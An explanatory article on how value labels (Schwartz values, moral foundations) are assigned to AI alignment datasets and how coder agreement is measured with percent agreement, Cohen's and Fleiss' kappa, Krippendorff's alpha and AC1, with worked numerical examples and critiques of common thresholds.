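# How valid are automated value labels in alignment datasets?

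## What is a value label, and how do alignment datasets get them?

A value label is a tag that marks a text as expressing, promoting or violating a named value, such as honesty, fairness or care. Social scientists label tweets and political messages to study how people argue about right and wrong. AI researchers label the conversations that developers use to train AI systems, the answers those systems give, and the questions used to test them. This work is part of AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave in line with what people want and value. A dataset may hold hundreds of thousands of texts, too many for a research team to read, so software assigns most of the labels.

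The word "value" also has an unrelated technical meaning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that a value in reinforcement learning is a numerical estimate of future reward, and warns that papers do not always distinguish this from the moral sense. Value labels concern principles and goals, not reward estimates.

### Preference pairs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for help getting revenge on a colleague. One response offers a plan. The other reads, "I won't help you harm him. If he cheated, report it to your manager." An annotator marks the refusal as chosen.

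The annotator may be a person or another AI model, comparing two answers. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that scores any response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. As Lambert notes, the response labeled "chosen" is only better than the alternatives on offer, and all the responses may be wrong. Some interfaces let annotators record how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce this to a win or loss before training.

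A pair therefore doesn't record why the annotator chose one response over the other. The annotator may have picked the refusal because it protects the colleague, because it sends the user to the proper authority, or because it was shorter. Nobody can tell from reading a hundred thousand pairs which values the training will strengthen. This matters to the public because, as *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) explains, some users complain that AI models exclude their values while including other people's, and outsiders cannot see which values the training data carry. Developers also need to know whether the values they trained a model toward appear in its answers. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, describes a student who asks an assistant for career advice, which any useful answer must address by weighing financial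 security against fulfilment or family expectations.

Someone has to add a value label after a preference is recorded, because marking a response as "chosen" doesn't show which value, if any, the choice reflects. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that a preference may reflect fluency, style or formatting as much as any value, and that people can reach the same answer from different values.

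*MAPES* (2026) describes one way to assign value labels, using UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose responses carry scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. For each value, the researchers subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, then assign the pair to the value with the largest positive gap. For example, if the chosen response scores 5 for honesty, the rejected one scores 3, and their other scores are equal, the pair becomes an honesty example. They discard pairs with no positive gap. The procedure is simple and repeatable, but it relies on the assumption that the value with the largest gap is the reason for the choice, and the actual reason may not be among the four values scored.

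*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) instead uses a list of 66 values. For each value and each pair of responses, a language model estimates the probabilities that a judge devoted to that value would prefer response A, prefer response B, or have no preference. Without the "no preference" option, a labeller would have to invent a connection between, for example, privacy and a pair of pasta recipes.

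### Schwartz's values and the moral foundations

Labels come from a value framework, a fixed list of values with definitions. Researchers most often use two lists borrowed from psychology.

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed one of them to describe what matters to people across cultures. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. The theory has ten, and their order forms a circle:

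- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge
- hedonism: pleasure for oneself
- achievement: success by social standards
- power: status, and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability of self, relationships and society
- conformity: restraint of actions that might harm others or break social expectations
- tradition: respect for inherited customs and religion
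- benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to
- universalism: the welfare of all people, and of nature

After universalism the circle returns to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. Pursuing success often brings status too, for example, so achievement sits beside power. Opposite values conflict, since seeking novelty undermines old customs and pursuing personal success can get in the way of helping others. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (achievement, power) to self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, puts tradition and conformity in a single wedge, with tradition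 at the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side of the circle.

Neighbouring values are hard to tell apart when labelling text. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with, such as parents or bosses, while tradition means deferring to customs. Benevolence and conformity both produce cooperative behaviour, but Schwartz separates them by motive. A benevolent person helps out of an inner commitment, while a conforming person helps to avoid trouble. A short text often shows the behaviour but leaves out the motive. Schwartz's evidence also comes from people who filled in questionnaires about their own priorities, so it supports the list of ten values as an account of people but doesn't show that a reader can identify those values in a paragraph.

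*Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later divided the same circle into 19 values. For instance, it split universalism into concern for others, care for nature, and tolerance.

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, is narrower and covers only intuitions about right and wrong. According to the theory, people everywhere share a few such intuitions, and cultures build different moralities on them. The original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and their matching vices are harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion and degradation. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. The theory describes moral thinking without recommending any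 of it, so a purity label is neither praise nor blame.

The list of moral foundations has changed over time. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues) divides fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit). The study looks beyond Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Other researchers add liberty. *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis* (Reinig, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reviews 116 papers. Moral foundations theory is by far the most common framework in them, but the label sets differ. Some papers use five labels, some use ten by counting each virtue and vice separately, and a few add foundations of their own. Even a label that two datasets share, such as "fairness", can have a different meaning in each.

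Alignment researchers also write their own lists of values. Obi and colleagues built theirs from articles in philosophy and ethics journals. Huang and colleagues had a language model name the values it found in each conversation, without a preset list, and then grouped the names.

### Four ways to assign a label

The oldest way to assign value labels is to have people read the texts. Trained coders work from a codebook, a document of definitions, rules and examples, and practise until they all apply it the same way. They can understand context and irony, but they are slow and expensive.

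In a dictionary method, people assign each word on a list to a value, such as "harm" to care and "cheat" to fairness, and a program counts how often the listed words appear in a text. Keyword matching is the simplest case. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used it to measure how often annotators wrote about themes such as fairness and safety, counting a theme as present whenever a record contained at least one word from that theme's list. Anyone can inspect such a list and easily rerun the count.

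A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that researchers train further on human-labelled texts so that it can label new ones. Obi and colleagues trained one on 6,501 hand-labelled items. Such a classifier learns to reproduce the human labels, including any mistakes in them.

An LLM annotator is a large language model that assigns labels by following a written prompt. It needs no training examples. The prompt takes the place of the codebook, but it may give very little guidance. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had people and language models label the same Russian texts with Schwartz's ten values. The people received an introduction to the theory and a guide with definitions and examples, while the models received only the ten names. In such a design, differences between human and machine labels may come from the instructions as well as from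 differences between people and models.

Teams can also combine these methods. A team may use an LLM to pick candidate texts, people to check them, and a classifier to label the rest, so the last tool used is a poor guide to where a label came from.

### One reply, several defensible labels

Whichever method a team uses, someone must first decide what counts as an instance of a value. The revenge case shows how much the labels depend on that decision.

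A value label depends on the unit, the stretch of text that receives the label. A labeller who works word by word finds "harm", "cheated" and "manager", while one who works by sentence finds care in the assistant's first sentence and fairness in its second. If the unit is the whole conversation, the user's wish to hurt someone also counts, so the text contains both harm and a refusal to do harm. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a public competition for value-labelling programs, uses the sentence as its unit, and Huang and colleagues use the conversation.

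Labels also depend on how many a coder may assign. Chetvergov and colleagues require exactly one, the most prominent. Under that rule, a coder using the moral foundations would probably choose "care", since the reply first refuses to do harm, though another coder could argue for "fairness". In Touché, a sentence can have several of the 19 refined Schwartz values, so coders don't have to choose just one, but they must decide how faint a trace of a value deserves a label. The guidance on power over resources partly addresses this by saying that words like "costs" or "budgets" signal the value only when they are an essential part of the sentence and bear on a decision.

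A text can also mention a value without endorsing it. The reply treats cheating as worth reporting, so most coders would say that it supports fairness. Authority is less clear, because one coder might see respect for the chain of command where another sees only a practical place to send a complaint. Touché has separate columns for values that a sentence helps to attain and values that it constrains, plus a setting for unclear cases. Chetvergov and colleagues label the value a situation expresses, whether or not the conduct is acceptable. Under that rule, a user's boast about humiliating a rival could be labeled as power even if no one approves of it.

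Labels also differ in whether they record who holds the value. In the revenge case, the user wants revenge, the assistant favours restraint, and a colleague who never speaks allegedly cheated. Reinig and colleagues criticise schemes that label a whole document or sentence without recording who holds the moral view. Huang and colleagues label the user's and the assistant's values separately, but apply a stricter rule to the user's to protect privacy. They count the assistant's values when it states or implies them, for example by redirecting a request, but the user's only when the user states them outright. Under these rules, the assistant in the revenge case would get a label like "harm prevention", while the user, who gave no principle, might get none.

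Schwartz's list leads to different disputes over the same two sentences. Refusing to harm the colleague might be benevolence, if he counts as someone close, or universalism, if he counts as any human being. Coders following Touché's instructions choose by whom the value concerns, using benevolence for individuals, family and friends, and universalism for social groups or people in general. But the colleague is the user's acquaintance and a stranger to the assistant, so this rule doesn't settle the label. The refined list also splits conformity into avoiding harm to others, which a coder could find in the first sentence, and following rules, which a coder could find in the second.

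None of these coders has made a mistake. They followed different rules, and "care" on its own does not reveal which.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders, or repeated runs of the same program, give the same labels. Researchers usually express it as an agreement coefficient, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Validity is the degree to which a label measures the value it names.

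High reliability does not guarantee validity. Suppose a codebook tells coders to write "care" for every text that contains the word "harm". They will agree almost perfectly, but they will also label "a late frost can harm tomatoes" as "care". Low reliability does limit validity, because when two coders apply the same rules to the same text and disagree, their labels cannot both be right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that researchers must ask whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. Averaging five people's value labels likewise helps only if the five were judging the value in question.

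Several kinds of evidence support validity, and some are stronger than others. Face validity means the labels look right to someone who reads a sample. This is quick to check and easy to satisfy, because a reader who sees the word "care" beside a text tends to find care in it. Content validity means the labels cover the whole concept. A care label that catches threats of violence but misses neglect and comfort covers only part of care. The name alone doesn't determine what the whole concept includes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise notes that people may all endorse truthfulness while defining it in conflicting ways.

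A third kind is agreement with a reference label, the label that a comparison treats as correct, usually a pooled judgment of several people. This is the most common test of automated labels, and it can be no better than the reference. Convergence means that separate measures of one value rise and fall together. Atari and colleagues tested their moral foundations questionnaire this way; people who score high on care should also score high on empathy. Prediction tests whether the labels predict something outside the labelled texts. If a team trains a model on pairs whose chosen responses carry a care label, the model should give more caring answers to new prompts. If it doesn't, inaccurate labels are one possible cause.

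### Precision, recall and specificity

When there is a reference to compare against, three figures describe a labeller's errors. Suppose a program checks 1,000 replies for care, and 100 of them show care according to the reference.

| | Care present | Care absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program labels "care" | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Program gives no label | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

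Precision is the share of labelled texts that deserve the label, here 80 of 150 (53%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of texts deserving the label that receive it, here 80 of 100 (80%). Specificity is the share of texts not deserving the label that the program leaves unlabelled, here 830 of 900 (92%).

Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that match the reference, is 91%. But a program that never used the label would score 90%, because prevalence, the share of texts in which the value is present, is only 10%. Prevalence also affects precision. If care appeared in only 20 of the 1,000 replies and the program's recall and specificity stayed the same, the program would find 16 of those 20 and wrongly label about 76 others, and precision would drop from 53% to about 17%. Precision measured on a dataset where care is common therefore does not apply to one where care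 is rare.

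## How is agreement between coders measured, and how much is enough?

Calculating precision and recall requires reference labels, which usually come from people. Researchers therefore have to show that their coders agree before treating the coders' labels as correct. They usually have two or more coders label the same texts independently, then compute an agreement coefficient.

Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, read 1,000 AI responses and mark the ones that express justice. Each marks 30, and they have 15 in common.

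| | Ben marks "justice" | Ben doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana marks "justice" | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Ana doesn't | 15 | 955 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

### From percent agreement to alpha

Percent agreement is the share of texts on which the coders gave the same answer. Ana and Ben match on the 15 responses that both marked and the 955 that neither marked, so their agreement is 97%.

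Most of that 97% comes from responses that have nothing to do with justice. If Ana and Ben had each picked 30 responses at random, without reading them, both would have picked a given response with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and both would have skipped it with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409. They would have agreed on 94.2% of the responses on average.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room the coders filled:

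kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For justice, kappa is (0.970 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two coders and estimates chance from each coder's own habits, multiplying Ana's rate of using a label by Ben's. An older coefficient, Scott's pi, pools the two coders' labels and uses one shared rate. Joseph Fleiss extended pi to larger groups in 1971 but named the result kappa, a choice that has caused confusion ever since, as Artstein and Poesio recount in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey. Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula as Cohen's, but observed agreement on a text becomes the share of coder pairs who gave it the same label. With c coders, of whom n chose a given label, that share is:

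agreement on one text = sum over labels of n(n − 1) / (c(c − 1))

If two of three coders mark a response as justice, one of the three pairs of coders agrees, and the response scores 0.33. Observed agreement is the average of these scores over all responses. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each label among all the labels given.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

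alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) sets out the steps for calculating alpha. Ana and Ben disagree on 30 of 1,000 responses, so observed disagreement is 0.03. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 2,000 would differ. The pool has 60 "justice" labels and 1,940 "not justice" labels, so expected disagreement is 2 × 60 × 1,940 / (2,000 × 1,999), or 0.0582. Alpha is 1 − 0.03/0.0582, again about 0.48.

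| Coefficient | Coders | Basis for chance | Missing labels | Label types | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | two | none | not allowed | categories | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | two | each coder's own label rates | not allowed | categories; ordered scales in a weighted version | 0.48 |
| Fleiss' kappa | two or more | pooled label rates | every text needs the same number of labels | categories | 0.48 |
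| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | pooled label rates, corrected for small samples | allowed | categories, ranks, numbers, sets | 0.48 |

For two coders with complete data, alpha and Cohen's kappa are roughly equal if both coders use each label at about the same rate, as Ana and Ben do. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement metrics, calls them mathematically equivalent, which is too strong. When one coder uses a label much more than the other, kappa is higher than alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a serious fault, because a systematic difference between coders is evidence of unreliability and should not raise the score. Artstein and Poesio are more forgiving, and compare the coders to two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. The two seldom agree, so when both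 recommend a stock, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. But Artstein and Poesio also prefer pi or alpha for judging whether other people could reproduce the labels. The choice rarely matters much in practice. In one of their examples, where one coder used a label for 30% of the items and the other for 40%, pi was 0.341 and kappa was 0.348.

Whether the labels are treated as ranked or unordered can matter far more. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five coders rated 40 newspaper articles on how they portrayed a political challenger's chances, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation treated the ratings as ranks and 0.48 when it counted every mismatch as equally bad, because most disagreements were only one step apart. The coders skipped 41 of the 200 possible ratings, but alpha can be calculated with missing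 ratings.

All these coefficients depend on how the team collected the labels. Artstein and Poesio summarise Krippendorff's requirements: written instructions fixed in advance, stated criteria for choosing coders, and at least three coders who work independently. They also list common violations, such as adding rules to the codebook during coding or letting coders discuss hard cases before recording a label. Using close colleagues as coders is also a problem, because they may agree only because they know the project's aims, and a stranger with the same codebook might not agree with them.

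### Rare values

Kappa is 0.48 despite 97% agreement because the coders rarely marked justice. If each coder marked 500 responses, with 485 in common, they would still have 30 disagreements and 97% agreement, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.94.

Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that when a label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one coder's positive labels that the other coder also gave. Ben confirmed 15 of Ana's 30 justice labels, a share of 0.50, and subtracting a small correction (15/970) gives a kappa of 0.48. Artstein and Poesio defend such low scores on the ground that reliable coders must be able to tell the categories apart. When nearly every text belongs to one category, coders can agree almost all the time without that ability, so the test is whether they agree on the rare cases.

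Artstein gives an extreme example from a project that searched a text of over 19,000 words and symbols for passages about gene renaming. Only about 200 of those words and symbols were in such passages. Two annotators who each marked 200, with none in common, would still agree that the other 98% of the text was not about gene renaming.

Coefficients turn negative when coders agree less often than expected by chance. If Ana and Ben had each marked 30 responses with none in common, they would have agreed on 94.0%, just below the 94.2% expected by chance, and kappa and alpha would both be −0.03. A value like that means the coders have shown no shared understanding of the label, not that they hold opposite views of it.

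A real example comes from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which assessed how natural language processing (NLP) papers describe their human annotation. To build a reference set, coders read 41 papers and recorded, for each annotation task, whether the paper reported details such as the annotators' pay, training and nation of origin. On nation of origin, the coders agreed 88.7% of the time, but alpha was −0.052. These figures fit a pattern in which both coders answered no for 63 of 71 tasks, only one answered yes for 8, and both answered yes for none. If both had answered yes for one of those 63 tasks, alpha would have been about 0.15. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the negative value to sparse data rather than real disagreement.

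The number of possible answers also affects how percent agreement compares with alpha. The same coders agreed on the total number of annotated items 49.3% of the time, with an alpha of 0.453. They agreed more often, 66.2% of the time, on whether the team had filtered its annotations afterwards, but alpha was only 0.194. Two coders are much more likely to match by luck on a yes-or-no question than when writing down a number.

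### Critics of chance correction

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* that the popular coefficients are calculated as if coders deliberately guessed at random. Ana and Ben read the responses and may have guessed only on a few hard ones. If so, the 94.2% allowance for chance is far too large, and their score of 0.48 is too low.

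The best-known alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula, in which K is the number of labels and p is the pooled share of each:

chance agreement for AC1 = (sum over labels of p(1 − p)) / (K − 1)

With two labels, AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5. For justice it is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.058, so AC1 is (0.97 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058), about 0.97. When both coders use each label at the same rate, AC1's chance term is one minus kappa's. Expected chance agreement for justice is therefore about 6% under AC1 and 94% under kappa.

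The choice of agreement statistic can change how reliable a published dataset looks. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how people and language models grade AI answers, annotators said yes to a question about completeness in only 11.8% of cases. Agreement on that question was 0.411 by kappa and 0.846 by AC1.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* compared many coefficients over hundreds of thousands of tables and found that AC1 gave fair estimates on uneven tables, but it recommends Holley and Guilford's G. With two labels, G sets chance agreement at 50%. G for Ana and Ben is 0.94.

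But a high AC1 does not show that coders can recognise a rare value. AC1 would still be about 0.94 if Ana and Ben had picked their 30 responses at random, or even if they had no justice label in common. Anyone training a model on the responses labelled "justice" needs to know whether a second coder would confirm those labels, and kappa and alpha come much closer to measuring that.

This reply doesn't answer the critics' valid point that alpha and kappa can change with how common a value is, even when the coders' skill stays the same. Suppose two coders each recognise justice in 80% of the texts that contain it and wrongly see it in 2% of the rest, with independent errors. If half the texts contain justice, they agree on 82% of texts and kappa is 0.63. If 3% of texts contain it, they agree on 95% and kappa is 0.43. Alpha and kappa describe a set of coders working on a particular collection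 of texts, so it is risky to rank two codebooks by alphas from datasets with different prevalence.

It makes sense to report several measures of agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, pairwise kappa and raw agreement for language models that judge the safety of AI answers, where nearly every label can be "no". It gives all three so that readers can tell inconsistent judging from the effect of lopsided labels. For a value label, it would also help to publish the four counts in a table like Ana and Ben's, since anyone can compute every two-coder coefficient from them.

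### Several labels on one text

So far each coder has answered yes or no about one value, but many value-labelling schemes allow several labels per text, so two coders can partly agree. If Ana labels a response "care" and "fairness" and Ben labels it only "care", an ordinary kappa that treats each combination of labels as a single category counts this as complete disagreement.

Alpha can give partial credit because its formula accepts any measure of distance between labels, as long as identical labels have a distance of zero. A common choice for sets is the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared labels divided by the number of distinct labels that either coder used. Ana and Ben share one label out of two, so their distance is 0.5. The Dice distance is more lenient. It doubles the number of shared labels, divides by the total number of labels the two coders gave, and subtracts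 the result from one, so Ana and Ben's distance is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

Here is a tiny dataset of four responses:

| Response | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | care | care |
| 2 | care, fairness | care |
| 3 | fairness | fairness |
| 4 | care, fairness | fairness |

If any difference counts as a complete mismatch, average observed disagreement is 0.50, expected disagreement is 0.75, and alpha is 0.33. With the Jaccard distance, observed disagreement falls to 0.25 and expected disagreement to 0.54, so alpha is 0.53. With the Dice distance, alpha is 0.64. Artstein and Poesio warn that alpha becomes hard to interpret because several distances are defensible and each gives a different value. Readers can learn little from an alpha for multi-label data unless the paper names the distance.

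The simpler approach is to treat each value as a separate yes-or-no question and report one alpha per value. This shows which values the coders understood in the same way. A single overall figure can hide these differences. Suppose Ana and Ben also label the 1,000 responses for care, each marking 300 and sharing 285. Alpha for care is 0.93. If the team pools the 2,000 decisions on care and justice, alpha is 0.89, and readers may never learn that justice scored 0.48. Care dominates the pooled figure because it has ten times as many positive labels as justice.

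Averaging the separate alphas instead of pooling the decisions gives every value equal weight, but the average doesn't show how much the alphas vary. In the reference set of Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the average over 25 categories is 0.585, but only ten categories reach 0.667, and the alphas range from −0.052 to 1.000. The 1.000 is for whether a paper reported its annotators' political orientation. None did, so every answer was no, expected disagreement was zero, and a strict application of the formula would divide by zero. Without that category, the average drops to 0.568.

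### Where to draw the line

The most commonly cited cut-offs come from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*. An alpha of at least 0.80 counts as good reliability, and one between 0.667 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio point out that the 1980 edition proposed the lower cut-off very cautiously. They also quote a later edition, in which Krippendorff called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

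The limits are this high because beating chance proves very little. Coders who have read a codebook should agree far more often than chance predicts, so Hayes and Krippendorff measure the distance from perfect agreement and ask how much unreliability the later analysis can tolerate. At 0.80, coders disagree one-fifth as often as chance predicts, and at 0.667, one-third as often. Ana and Ben, who mark 30 responses each, have 15 shared labels and would need 21 to reach 0.667 and 25 to reach 0.80.

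Other scales set much lower thresholds. The statisticians Landis and Koch called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The justice labels have moderate agreement on that scale, but on Krippendorff's they can't support even a tentative conclusion. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the scale also can't be applied to AC1, because AC1 values aren't comparable with kappa values.

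There are so many scales for interpreting agreement that a team can usually find one that describes its result favorably. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read two AI responses before choosing one, reports an alpha of 0.25 and calls it fair agreement. Kunilovskaya and colleagues describe their 0.585 as decent. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* applies a stricter standard, stating that its alpha of 0.571 for single annotators' grades falls below Krippendorff's level.

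That study then relies on a panel's average grade, which has a reliability of 0.802. This figure is an intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in the averages that comes from real differences between the answers. Averaging is legitimate because individual slips partly cancel out when several people grade the same answer, but the panel figure applies only if the final dataset also uses panel averages. A team that measures agreement on a small sample and then gives each remaining text to one coder should judge its labels by the single-coder figure.

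There are good arguments against any fixed cut-off. James cites work by Wong and colleagues, who consider universal thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and prefer to compare a result with that of a repeat of the same study. How much agreement is enough also depends on what the labels are for. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of a machine-learning system's performance. Systems coped with noisy labels when the errors were random, but even highly reproducible labels caused problems when the disagreements followed a pattern that a system could learn. A dataset with an alpha of 0.6 and scattered errors may therefore train a better classifier than one with an alpha of 0.8 in which one coder consistently reads "justice" more broadly than the other.

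Artstein and Poesio still want an acceptable level of agreement before anyone uses the labels, because a program can learn a meaningless pattern. They give no universal figure and call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art". For value labels, it seems reasonable to keep 0.80 and 0.667 as warning thresholds, apply them to each value separately, and require a team that falls short to explain why the disagreement is acceptable for its particular use. More error is acceptable in a rough estimate of which topics come up often in a million conversations than in a claim that one response is fairer than another.

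### Small samples

A cut-off also suggests more precision than most studies have. In the example with 40 newspaper articles, alpha was 0.76, and Hayes and Krippendorff estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping. A program drew pairs of ratings at random from the data, recomputed alpha, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. There was a 95% chance that the true alpha was below 0.80 and about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70, so the labels would fail a standard of 0.80 but meet one of 0.70.

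Rare values make the coefficient less precise, because it depends on the few texts that someone marked. Ana and Ben read 1,000 responses, but only 45 received a justice label from either coder. A standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.64 for their coefficient of 0.48.

Many teams check agreement on 100 texts. If Ana and Ben each marked three of 100 responses, alpha would be −0.03 if none of their choices matched, 0.32 if one did, 0.66 if two did and 1.00 if all three did. One fewer match would therefore lower alpha from perfect agreement to just below the limit for tentative conclusions.

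According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff recommends a sample in which each category occurs often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two coders each mark a value in 3% of texts, they would agree on the positive label by chance in 9 of every 10,000 texts, so the sample would need more than 5,500 texts. Few teams can pay to label that many. Adding texts that are likely to contain the rare value costs less, but it changes the prevalence, so the alpha from the enriched sample no longer describes the original dataset.

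### What papers report

To interpret an alpha, a reader needs to know how many coders there were, what training and instructions they had, and how common each label was. Much of this is missing from published work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested six language models on their reference set, then used the best one to extract such details from 1,603 NLP papers published between 2018 and 2025, which together described 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers gave the source of the annotators for 90.4% of tasks and the number of annotated items for 86.0%. They reported any training for only 18.7%, and released guidelines full enough to repeat the work for 34.1%. They also often left out the agreement value itself.

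These rates may make the field's reporting look better than it is, because the researchers found papers by searching for words such as "annotator" in titles and abstracts, which probably favours authors who take annotation seriously. Reporting was weaker when people judged a model's output than when they built a dataset. It has improved since 2018, though the researchers found no clear jump after a major group of NLP conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022.

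James cites a review of 591 datasets by Klie and colleagues, who found that many papers report a kappa without considering label imbalance, sample size or annotator expertise. The coefficients in the moral-annotation studies that Reinig and colleagues list, which range from −0.03 to 0.91, should also be read with caution because they come from different label sets and formulas.

### Agreement on a mistake

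Even an alpha of 0.90 from a large sample would not show that the justice labels correctly identify justice, because all these formulas compare labels only with other labels.

Two runs of a dictionary method, such as a word list for justice, over the 1,000 responses will match on every response and give an alpha of 1.00, however poor the list is. Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish stability, the consistency of repeated results, from reproducibility, which requires different observers who work independently from common instructions. Rerunning a program tests only stability, and so does checking that a language model gives the same label each time it receives the same prompt.

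Coders who work independently can also make the same mistakes. Artstein and Poesio write that two observers of an event "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Ana and Ben might both assume that any demand for punishment expresses justice, including a user's wish to see a rival humiliated. Each shared mistake counts as an agreement and raises alpha. If a third coder with a different background disagrees with them, alpha will fall, even though the team has learned that some of its labels are wrong. Artstein and Poesio recommend using more than two coders partly because a larger group is less likely to share an odd reading of the guidelines.

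Krippendorff notes that researchers can also use alpha to measure accuracy, by comparing a coder's labels with a trusted standard instead of with another coder's. For values such as justice or care, though, that standard usually consists of other people's labels, which may contain the same mistakes.

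## How consistently do trained people code values?

People who have studied a value framework for weeks still often disagree about which values a short text expresses. The best evidence comes from two collections of social media posts that undergraduate research assistants labelled with the moral foundations. Other researchers have since used both collections to train classifiers and test language models, so the students' judgments are the standard for many automated labels.

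### Thirteen students and 35,108 tweets

Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) collected 35,108 tweets for the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, on seven topics including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Thirteen students attended repeated training sessions, and early on they discussed disagreements and sometimes changed labels. At least three of them labelled each tweet independently. They could choose any of ten values, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations, or mark the tweet as nonmoral.

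Fleiss' kappa varied widely from topic to topic:

| Value | Lowest topic | Median topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Harm | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Cheating | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Betrayal | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Authority | −0.10 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Subversion | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Purity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
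| Degradation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The highest of these 70 results was 0.64, for loyalty in tweets about Black Lives Matter. This is below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. For seven of the ten values, the lowest kappa came from a set of hate-speech tweets, 90% of which the coders considered nonmoral.

The published table also has a column for the whole corpus, but its figures match those for Hurricane Sandy in every row, which looks like a copying error. Reinig and colleagues give the corpus's agreement as 0.16 to 0.46, the range in that column, so their figures probably describe only the hurricane tweets.

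Hoover and colleagues expected low kappas because most values are rare, so they also report PABAK, which adjusts kappa for prevalence and bias. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, the same as Holley and Guilford's G. They consider agreement reasonably high by this measure. However, on the hate-speech tweets, where only 6 of 4,961 received a purity label, PABAK for purity is 0.98 but kappa is 0.10. A high PABAK, like a high AC1, doesn't show that coders can recognise a rare value.

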